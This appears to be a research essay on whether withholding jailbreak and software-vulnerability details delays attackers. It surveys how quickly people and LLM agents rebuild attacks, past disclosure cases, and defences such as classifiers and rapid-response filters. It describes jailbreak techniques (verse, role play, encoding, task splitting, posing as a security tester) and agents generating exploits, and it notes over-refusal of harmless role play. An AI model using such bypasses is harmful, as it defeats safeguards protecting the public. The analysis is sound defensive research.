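For an attacker with a large collection of published attacks, a model's worst result matters more than its average. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looks very safe on average, and half of the 30 attacks never worked on it. But one worked 82% of the time, and an attacker could find it by rebuilding all 30, which would take about 14 hours of machine time at 28.2 minutes each.

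The best way to automate the trial and error also depends on the target model. Against GPT-4, attacks that revise their text in response to the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, while attacks that produce several versions and keep the best succeeded 45.0% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, revising succeeded 26.8% of the time and producing several versions 50.9%. One possible reason is that some models' refusals reveal more than others' about why an attack failed.

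All ten models date from before 2026, and newer ones may resist these particular attacks better, as FAR.AI's estimates suggest some do. Results will probably still vary between models, so a description that gives one reader a working attack in an afternoon may give a reader with a different target nothing usable.

### Software exploits built from public records

Software security has a longer record of the same problem. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known software flaw a number and an entry that briefly describes the flaw, lists the affected versions, and links to public material such as a security advisory, the patch or, in some cases, a proof of concept. Many entries have no working exploit. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, explain that the records exist to tell administrators what to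 update, and that people often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons. A CVE entry without a proof of concept is therefore much like a jailbreak paper published without its prompts.

Turning such entries into exploits used to take a lot of skilled work. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or nearly ten hours per flaw.

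In 2024, Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them with the CVE description and 7% without it. Few other experiments make this comparison, and this one had a small sample. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found information that wasn't in the description.

Ullah and colleagues ran a much larger test with a system called CVE-Genie. Its agents collect whatever each flaw's entry links to, install the vulnerable version of the software, write an exploit, and write a program to check that it works. Of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, the system reproduced 428, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The flaws were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The human project covered only one difficult kind of flaw, so its ten hours of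 work are only loosely comparable, but that difference can't fully explain such a large fall in cost.

The system often succeeded without a public proof of concept, though having one seemed to help. Among the 25 most common types of weakness in the study, it reproduced 56% of the flaws that had a public proof of concept and 43% of those that had none (again calculated from the paper's table). The 13-point difference is only approximate, because the paper also gives an overall count of 231 successes without a proof of concept, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown.

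To test the effect of missing information, Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that the system had consistently reproduced from the full record and removed parts of that record. The system reproduced 11 without the advisory and proof of concept, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description and the software's source code. This shows that when an agent can build an exploit from the full record, the description and source code are often enough. The rate of 9 out of 15 can't be generalized to all software flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose easy cases.

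Missing details made the attack slower and more expensive. For one flaw in a Python library, the system spent 9 minutes and $0.67 when it had the patch but not the advisory. With only the description, its first run failed, and the two runs together took 20 minutes and cost $4.50, almost seven times as much but still a small sum. The description was a single sentence, but it named the function at fault and the kind of input that breaks it, which is most of what an exploit for a simple flaw needs.

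### How little information is enough

A CVE description can contain much more than a general idea. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one on 40 critical flaws in web applications. For each flaw, the agents received the type of weakness, its location in the source code, the code itself and a running copy of the application, but no description of the flaw and no patch. They exploited 30% of the flaws within five attempts, compared with 10% for existing tools that had only the running application.

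Besides the hint about where to look, the agents had the source code, which the other tools did not, so the hint doesn't explain the whole improvement. Dividing the work among several agents also helped, because a single agent with the same information exploited only 17.5% of the flaws. Still, the system exploited 12 of the 40 flaws when it was given the type and location of each weakness but nothing about how to exploit it. A developer who announces "an access-control flaw in this file" without further detail may be disclosing more than they intend, at least if the code is public.

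In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft exploits for 68 flaws at six levels of information. They began with the description alone and then added the CVE number, structured data from a national vulnerability database, security advisories and related material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The drafts improved substantially when the structured data was added, and then the gains levelled off. If this holds more widely, withholding the later material achieves less than withholding the first structured details, which are usually public within days.

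This result has a serious weakness, however, because nobody ran the drafts. Another language model compared each one with a known exploit and scored it out of 26, giving points for things such as documentation and safety as well as accuracy. The best model averaged about 17 on the harder group of flaws, but that score can't be converted into a share of working exploits. Some models may also have seen exploits for these flaws in training, since they had already been published. CyberGym, a benchmark that inspired the six levels, uses a stricter test that runs each exploit and counts it only if it crashes the flawed version of the software and does not crash the repaired version.

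Chen and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model on past exploits, using examples from more than 4,500 CVE entries. Its average score rose from 6.6 to 9.4 on the harder flaws but fell from 13.5 to 10.2 on a simpler type. This mixed result is weak evidence, but it suggests that publishing artifacts carries a risk authors seldom consider. A published exploit can help people attack the flaw it was written for, and it can also be used to train models to build exploits from descriptions of other flaws.

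### When missing details stop the agents

Other agents have done much worse. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried 20 agents on a few flaws, then tested the best three on 80 flaws in web applications. The best combination of agent and model reproduced 22.5% of the 80 within three tries. It did fairly well on flaws in self-contained libraries, where it reproduced 63% of one type, but failed on every flaw that involved injecting commands into a database.

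Logging in was a common obstacle. On 12 flaws of the database type, the researchers compared three levels of help. The best agent triggered 67% of the flaws when given a login token, 50% when told to log in by itself, and 8% when told nothing about logging in. Login details are practical information unrelated to the idea of the attack, and an author might leave them out without thinking about it.

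This is the best evidence that omissions can matter a great deal, but it probably overstates how much they protect against a real attacker. Liu and colleagues did not let the agents use a browser, which makes logging in much harder than it is for a person. A person would also quickly see that the application required a password. Much of the agents' trouble in the main test came from installing the vulnerable application, which the best combination managed for only 29% of the flaws. Someone attacking a live website or a chatbot can skip that step.

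The models in the study also dated from mid-2025, and agents have improved quickly since then. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, discovered thousands of vulnerabilities. A result showing that agents can't do something with incomplete information should therefore be treated as provisional. But success isn't always cheap. Chen and colleagues also note that Anthropic, working with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs and got two working exploits. That is roughly $2,000 per exploit, compared with less than $3 per attempt for CVE-Genie across a broad mix of software.

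Many models refuse to write exploits, which can also slow an agent down. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, even though the researchers used classic single-message jailbreak prompts. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after small changes to the wording. An attacker who depends on a commercial model may have to jailbreak it before it will help build the attack, but this barrier seems unreliable, and attackers can avoid it by using open-weight models.

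### Which disclosure levels the experiments compare

The experiments that measured success by running the attacks varied different kinds of information, so their figures don't form a single scale.

| What the researchers tested | Success with less information | Success with more information |
|---|---|---|
| Five jailbreaks | 66.5% with the paper | 86.3% with the paper and code |
| 15 easy software flaws | 60% with the description and source code | 100% with the full record (the reason for choosing them) |
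| 15 known flaws, in 2024 | 7% without the description | 87% with it |
| 40 critical web flaws | 10% with the running application | 30% with the type and location of the flaw and the source code |
| 12 web flaws behind a login | 8% with no help logging in | 67% with a login token |

The jailbreak test compares a paper that describes the mechanism, and often prints the template, to one that also comes with code. The test on 15 easy flaws compares a specific description of a mechanism to a record that includes a working example. The 2024 test compares almost no disclosure to a description, so it is closer to the bottom of the disclosure scale. The test on 40 web flaws also starts with almost no disclosure, but it adds the class of weakness, the exact location and the source code at the same time. The login test doesn't compare disclosure levels, since a paper could reveal everything about an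 attack and still not mention the login.

None of these tests isolates an idea that fits in one sentence, such as the advice to rewrite a request as verse. A CVE description may be equally short, but it concerns a particular flaw in a particular program, and in most of these tests the agent could also read that program's code. Advice about verse is harder to use in that it names no particular model or weakness, but easier in that it applies to many models and an attacker can test it by typing. We therefore can't tell from the software results whether a one-sentence jailbreak idea is easier or harder to use than a CVE entry.

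The most common disclosure decision in jailbreak papers is whether to print the working prompts, and no experiment has shown whether withholding them delays attackers by an evening or by weeks. An experiment could give one group a one-sentence description of the attack, another the full paper without its prompts, and a third the paper with its prompts, then measure how long each group takes to get a working attack on the same model. It would need to include people as well as agents, and models that the original paper didn't test.

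## What happened after details were withheld, and did attackers follow?

Experiments can show how quickly an agent rebuilds an attack, but not whether anyone with bad intentions would do the same. Past cases offer some evidence. The table covers six in which someone withheld, or proposed to withhold, the details of a weakness or of risky research.

| Case | Public | Withheld | Time until others had it | Documented harm |
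|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | The type of attack and the fix | How the new attack worked | 13 days | Advertising fraud through one provider's server, and a poisoned server in China |
| Security patches, in tests of 2008 and 2026 | The patch | An explanation of the flaw | Seconds to hours | None from the tests |
| H5N1 flu papers, 2011–2012 | The main finding | Methods and results, but only as a proposal | Unknown, because both papers appeared in full | None |
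| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Repairs to Linux | The flaws behind the repairs | About two months | No confirmed attacks in the following weeks |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The paper and the smallest model | The largest model and its training data | Six months | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | That somebody had found a bypass | The report describing it | Hours for the outline, four days for more | No known misuse, but customers lost the model for nearly three weeks |

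### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found an unusually effective way to attack the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNS servers save, or cache, the answers they receive. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a server to save a forged answer. The server then sends everyone who relies on it to the wrong address, which could host a copy of their bank's website.

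As far as anyone knows, nothing leaked in the first 14 weeks. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, reconstructed the dates for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers coordinate disclosures. Engineers met at Microsoft on 31 March to discuss the flaw, and the centre then contacted about 150 vendors. The vendors released patches together on 8 July.

The announcement on 8 July disclosed the class of weakness and the fix. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008, since revised) names three weaknesses that specialists already knew and mentions new, very effective ways of combining them. It also explains the fix, which makes attackers guess an extra number. Kaminsky withheld the method of combining the weaknesses until a conference talk on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then.

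Halvar Flake, another security researcher, argued in *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008) that this request gave nobody extra time. He supposed that an average person with some security background would need *N* days to work out the flaw, while a clever criminal with money at stake might need only *N*/4. If *N* were 4, criminals would have the attack after a day, and everyone else would spend the rest of the month feeling safe. Without public guessing, nobody would find out what *N* was. So on 21 July he posted a guess. He had done almost no work on network protocols and had prepared by reading a beginner's text for a few minutes every other evening. He said his guess was almost certainly wrong.

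Less than 15 hours later, natron (2008) described it as close but incomplete in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, a message to another mailing list. By then the security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in confidence, had published an explanation that supplied the missing part and then taken it down, but subscribers' news readers had already saved copies.

This only partly supports the claim that outsiders can work out whatever a careful announcement leaves out. Flake, an outsider with little knowledge of DNS, worked out most of the attack in 13 days of spare time, but an insider supplied the rest. Nobody knows how long the public would have taken to correct Flake's guess without Matasano, though other researchers were already replying to it that day.

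US-CERT's *DNS Cache Poisoning Vulnerability and Mitigation Strategies* (2008) dates the first working exploit to be made public to 23 July, two days after the leak. It was part of Metasploit, a free security-testing toolkit that criminals can also use. DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, lists two more versions from the next day.

Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July, a week after the code came out. One affected H D Moore, the founder of Metasploit, who described it on a blog now run by Rapid7 (2008). Attackers had poisoned an AT&T server in Texas so that people trying to reach Google also loaded hidden advertisements that earned the attackers money. Moore called it "a five minute annoyance" in which nobody lost data. Faber also lists a poisoned server at a Chinese internet provider on 21 August.

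These attacks are documented misuse, but they don't show that criminals can rebuild an attack from an idea, because ready-made code was public before either attack. If anything, they suggest that the code mattered. A more discreet attacker could have started earlier without anyone noticing.

The 13 days were useful because people were installing patches. Faber measured servers inside organisations and found 62% vulnerable shortly after the announcement. The share fell by about 10 points in the first week and about 8 points each week after that, so roughly half were still vulnerable when the details leaked. About a quarter were still vulnerable after a month. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough, and that the leak allowed attacks before the patching was finished. Some owners were slow to patch even after an attack. Moore checked 19 of the provider's regional servers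 and found 12 unpatched.

The patch did not fully fix the flaw either. In August, a message on an ICANN mailing list reported that Evgeniy Polyakov, a programmer in Moscow, had poisoned a patched server in under ten hours using two fairly powerful computers and a fast connection.

People at many companies kept the details secret for 14 weeks, but the details came out less than two weeks after the public learned on 8 July that the flaw existed. Until then, outsiders had no particular reason to look for it. Afterwards they knew that it was serious, roughly where it was, and what the repair changed. MacKenzie described the same effect on a much larger scale in the history of the atomic bomb, although here the patches also gave researchers something to study.

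### What a patch reveals

When a company repairs a flaw without explaining it, people can still find the details by comparing the old program with the new one, as security specialists have done for decades. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes a Windows flaw whose discoverers, a group called Last Stage of Delirium, refused to disclose any details because it was so serious. The post's writer worked on intrusion detection and needed those details to protect customers, so he and his colleagues recovered them from Microsoft's patch and built their own exploit. The Blaster worm used the same flaw to spread between Windows computers in August 2003, less than four weeks after the patch.

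In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. Their system finds the new check and calculates an input that would fail it. That input will probably harm the unpatched version, which lacks the check. The system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. For three of the five, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

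At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Microsoft's update service to even request a new patch. Brumley and colleagues therefore advised that "those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit."

Errata Security thought this was overstated. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit, and several of theirs at first only crashed or froze the target. Errata Security divided making a full exploit into five steps and argued that the system automated the one that usually takes the least time. But in the same post, it estimated that somebody probably builds a working exploit for a major flaw by hand within a day of the patch. The two sides disagreed about automation, but both accepted that a patch reveals the flaw.

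Language models can now do more of the remaining steps. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. From 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, the model built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. The researchers also gave it 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the source code. The model produced proofs of concept for 18 of the 21 flaws, the first in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). For eight of the flaws it also built exploits that gave an attacker greater control of the machine, all within 18 hours. SecurityWeek compared this with Anthropic's estimate that a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices.

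Anthropic was testing its own product and had some interest in impressive results. It also acknowledged that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. *PoCEvolve* (2026), an academic test, suggests that the trend doesn't depend on one company's best model. It used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, to build proofs of concept from patches. It succeeded for 58.4% of the flaws, at an average of 26 minutes and about 9 cents per flaw. Errata Security's old objection still applies, since turning a proof of concept into a usable attack can take much more work.

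Real attackers used to be much slower than this. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean time between a patch and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025.

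However, that figure can't measure how quickly attackers learn from patches. It is negative because attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). They found or bought those flaws without help from the patch. Much of the fall may therefore reflect risk that existed before any disclosure.

A flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software is a clearer case of attackers following a disclosure. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited it before Microsoft's patches of July 2025, and that three more began exploiting it afterwards. One group used SharePoint flaws to install ransomware. The counts don't show whether the later groups worked from the patch, from someone else's code or from traces of the earlier attacks.

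Patches also ended the secrecy around Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in processor design that let a program read data it shouldn't be able to access. Jann Horn of Google reported his findings to the chip makers on 1 June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to announce them on 9 January 2018. They kept the secret for months, but programmers develop the Linux operating system in public. From the autumn, outsiders could watch them rush through a large change to how Linux handles memory. The change would slow many computers, and nobody gave a convincing reason for it.

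In late December an engineer at the chip maker AMD argued on a public mailing list that his company's processors didn't need the change. He mentioned speculative execution, a technique in which a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need, and this was a strong hint about the flaw. The news site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January. The next day Erik Bosman, a researcher in Amsterdam, announced that he had reproduced it, and Google and its partners published the details six days early because of public speculation about the flaw.

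Over the following weeks, anti-virus firms collected programs containing the researchers' published demonstration code. Most looked like experiments, and nobody confirmed an attack on real victims. Outsiders had rebuilt the attack from very indirect clues, but the ones known to have done so were again researchers.

### A language model and two flu papers

The language model GPT-2 is a case where the withheld artifact was expensive to make. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to produce spam and false news. It published a much smaller version and a paper describing the method, but withheld the training data and most of the training code. It then released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

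On 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size model. They had adapted the public code of a similar model, collected their own training text, and used free cloud computing that they valued at about $50,000. OpenAI published the original on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The staged release kept a comparable model out of public hands for about six months. The two graduates mostly lacked computing time, since the paper had disclosed the idea and the rest was known engineering. Copying a jailbreak doesn't take that much computing, so the same obstacle wouldn't slow attackers. We also can't tell from this case whether the delay prevented any harm. Misuse may have been rare because OpenAI was cautious or because the model wasn't useful enough to attackers. The lack of evidence of misuse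 after a copy became public fits the second explanation a little better.

In biology, a government board proposed withholding details and then changed its mind. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Fouchier had already made the main finding public at a conference in September.

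On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. It did so partly because the revised papers described a less immediate danger than members had first thought. Fouchier made clear, for example, that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. Flu experts had also argued that laboratories watching for dangerous strains needed the data, and the board had received a confidential security briefing.

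Redaction was also impractical, because it made sense only if the right scientists could still get the details, and officials had not found a workable way to give them controlled access. That left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing. One dissenting member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce the result it did.

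*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No known harm followed. But the redaction never took effect, so the case is no evidence of how long outsiders would have needed to work out the missing details. It does show that a plan to withhold details can fail before any attacker tests it, if nobody has arranged to get the details to legitimate users.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

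In June 2026 the US government held the details of an attack that got past Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic was the first to describe it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

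The government gave little public explanation. It cited national security powers, and Anthropic understood it to believe that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026) reprints Anthropic's statement from that evening, in which the company said that the order contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic also summarised the method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, so the attack idea was public within hours.

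Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security, gave a fuller description by 16 June. Anthropic had shown her the government's report but, she said, wasn't paying her. She said researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several steps and manual work. Moussouris argued that this wasn't a bypass. She wrote that defenders do the same every day, and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

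Anthropic's final account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), identifies the researchers as Amazon employees. They had got the model to find several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It still treated the method as a borderline bypass and trained a new filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

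Both accounts that play down the danger depend on access that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to want the model back. Outsiders could at least check its claim about weaker models if they had the report. The government has published nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had stronger evidence or read the same report differently.

The case provides almost no evidence about whether attackers would have followed. Willison's access ended at about 10 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, less than five hours after the order arrived. When Moussouris's description came out, nobody could try it on Fable 5, and the filter was in place when the model came back. The manual steps remain unpublished. But the case does show that there is little to withhold when an idea fits into one clause, as it does with adversarial poetry. For several days the secrecy mainly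 affected customers and outside experts, who could not judge whether the danger justified the shutdown.

### Secrets that nobody hears about

These famous cases are a poor sample because they make withholding look less effective than it is. When a researcher withholds an attack's details and nobody ever rebuilds it, there is no leak to report and usually no article. People remember the DNS flaw partly because the secret came out early, and the 14 weeks it held are on record only because of the leak that followed.

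Misuse is also underreported, because someone who quietly rebuilds a jailbreak for fraud has no reason to announce it. Moore's colleagues noticed the poisoned server because friends and relatives saw an error in place of a Google page, and a more competent forgery might have gone unnoticed for longer. The table therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and an empty space in its last column doesn't prove that nothing happened.

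### What known attackers do

Companies that run language models publish threat reports describing what attackers tried, based on the accounts the companies have caught. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's threat intelligence group described how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Google's Gemini models. The group saw no original or persistent attempts to break the safeguards. Some users copied jailbreak prompts that were already public, made small changes to the final request, and failed.

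This is some of the best evidence for withholding artifacts. These attackers had government backing and still pasted what they found, so they would presumably have pasted a paper's prompts too if those had been public and effective. However, Google can only describe the users it detected, and a jailbreak that worked well might also have helped its user avoid detection.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for a security company doing authorised tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Researchers had described both kinds of deception long before. But the attackers could have thought of a false identity without reading any research, and Anthropic did not establish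 where they got their methods. The case therefore shows that attackers used ideas that are in the literature, but not that they got them from it.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the attackers it had caught were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster. All three companies agree that most of the misuse they detect is technically ordinary, though they are describing their own products and decide which cases to publish.

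Researchers had noticed the same thing before chatbots became the main target. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared academic attacks on machine-learning systems with what criminals do. Many academic attacks use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the model's output, and they often assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system. The researchers examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or altered company logos. Criminals have little reason to use a more sophisticated method when a simple one works.

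Apruzzese and colleagues found that criminals favor attacks that take little effort, such as blurring a logo. Attackers may therefore often ignore research on attacks that need a laboratory's computers or inside knowledge of the model, and publishing it may do little harm. But many jailbreaks are as easy as blurring a logo. Rewriting a request as verse, for example, requires no mathematics and no access to the model's parameters, so it is much closer to what the criminals were doing than to the attacks in the journals.

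## Why does fixing the reported examples often leave the weakness in place?

An attack as simple as rewriting a request in verse is easy to change after a developer blocks it. Suppose Icaro Lab privately sends a developer its 20 withheld poems. The developer can block those texts within hours, but somebody who writes a new poem may still get an answer. How much a fix helps depends on whether the developer blocks particular instances, blocks the whole family of attacks, or removes the cause.

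| Repair | What the developer does about the poems | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Blocks the 20 texts and close copies of them | A new poem |
| Family | Trains the model or a filter to catch harmful requests in verse | A different disguise, or verse combined with another method |
| Cause | Makes refusals hold for every form of request that the model understands | Nothing that depends on disguise, if the repair succeeds |

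How broad a repair is depends on the range of attacks considered. A repair aimed at verse could cover an endless number of poems, but verse is only one of many ways to change the style of a request. Two months after reporting the attack with poems, the same lab reported success with short stories, which that repair might not have stopped.

### How developers attempt a repair

The most direct method is further safety training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the attack paired with refusals. This changes the model itself, so it needs no extra software, but it is hard to predict how far the effect will spread beyond the examples.

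Developers can also improve the classifiers that screen requests and answers, which are separate and often smaller models. A classifier that screens answers can stop one partway, and it doesn't have to recognise verse, because instructions for making a poison look much the same whether the request was a poem or a plain question. This advantage disappears if the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer.

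Account monitoring does not change the model. The company looks for signs of misuse in past conversations and can close the accounts involved. The companies in the previous section caught the attackers they described this way. Monitoring makes trial and error riskier for an attacker, because a long run of refused requests is easy to notice. But it comes too late if one answer is enough to do harm, and a banned user may be able to open another account.

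### Why a model's abilities outrun its refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation that researchers still use, called mismatched generalisation. Developers first train a language model on an enormous and varied collection of text, from which it learns to handle many languages, styles and codes. They then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model can therefore understand forms of input that its safety training didn't cover, and it may not refuse a harmful request written in one of them.

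In one test, Wei and colleagues sent requests in a standard encoding that makes ordinary text look like nonsense. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand them. GPT-4, a more capable model, could read them, which created a new weakness. It answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were encoded, compared with 3% when they were in plain text. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse. They also described a separate cause, competing objectives, in which an attacker uses the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions against its training to refuse.

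The researchers found what looks like a fix for a whole family of attacks. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. But other methods still worked. The researchers used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. Claude refused all of them when asked plainly, but at least one of 28 attacks got an answer to each. The fix also went too far, because Claude refused even a harmless request in a role-play format.

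Mismatched generalisation is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence was indirect, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". The later work on poetry fits the hypothesis fairly well, since the model Sorokoletova and colleagues studied recognised verse but often answered the harmful poems. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks. It suggests that methods that fail separately can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

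### Old attacks on current models

If developers routinely fixed whole families of attacks, well-known methods should have stopped working by now. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports how eight open-weight models respond to such methods. The researchers sent the models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first plainly and then in versions produced by known types of attack. They keep the attack prompts private.

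On average, the attack raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if every model counts equally, the five larger ones must average about zero. Three of those five, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly.

That could mean the larger models are robust. But Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, that the automated judge may have made mistakes, or that the models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused for that reason alone. In the last case, the developers would have made a family repair, but an unfamiliar disguise might still work.

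Attacks weakened refusals most for the kinds of request that models refused most reliably when asked plainly. Unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about weapons of mass harm from 3.65% to 17.85%. Mismatched generalisation would predict this if refusals depend on the plain form of a request, although hazards that start near zero also have more room to rise. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective, succeeding 35.7% of the time on average. Anthropic had apparently trained a model against harmful role play by 2023, but one company's repair doesn't protect another company's models. Fang and colleagues also found an attack that always worked on one model and never on another.

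The researchers chose the benchmark's 24 requests per hazard because most trial models handled them safely but at least two did not, so the requests are not a random sample. Each attack is a single message, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker continues the conversation. The benchmark also doesn't compare models before and after a repair, so it isn't clear whether developers tried to fix these attacks and failed or never tried.

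The automated judge is a more serious problem. On a sample labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which Maple and colleagues acknowledge is above their target. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the main test, because at the 37.9% rate it would have flagged at least that share of all responses even if every one was safe, and it flagged only 18.65% of those under attack. The actual rate is unknown. If it was higher for responses under attack, which are harder to assess, some of the 7.57-point increase isn't real. The 21-point increase for smaller models is harder to attribute to such errors, but it comes from only three models. The researchers had also used one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, to write prompts for one attack and to choose attack settings, which may have exaggerated its weakness.

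### Repairs that reach beyond the examples

Defences can generalise too. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of an attack. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.

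Averaged across three models, the success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategies and more than 15-fold on variants that the classifier had not seen. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% of the time when it had the full set of imitations.

Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that blocks text matching certain patterns. It worked well against the strategies used to build it, but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the other filter did. Both filters were built from the same examples, so how much a repair covers depends on the method as well as on what researchers report.

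A 15-fold reduction in an attack's success rate can still leave the attack usable. An attack that worked 60% of the time before the repair would work 4% of the time afterwards, so an attacker would need about 25 independent attempts per success. An automated attacker can make 25 attempts quickly, but each one gives the company another chance to notice the account. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that rapid repair suits misuse that takes many exchanges and is inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm.

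The variants in the study also closely resembled the originals, for example by using a different code from the one the classifier had seen. The researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can study what the filter blocks and design around it. Researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences have often broken those defences, sometimes within hours of release.

### Filters based on subject matter

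A developer can filter for dangerous subjects instead of blocking each new disguise. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about which content to allow and forbid, had a model generate examples, and trained input and output classifiers on them. In automated tests with jailbreaks not used in training, the system refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

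The researchers work at Anthropic, which also paid outsiders to attack the system. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for an early prototype, though that prototype refused more requests than later versions did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses, found a universal jailbreak.

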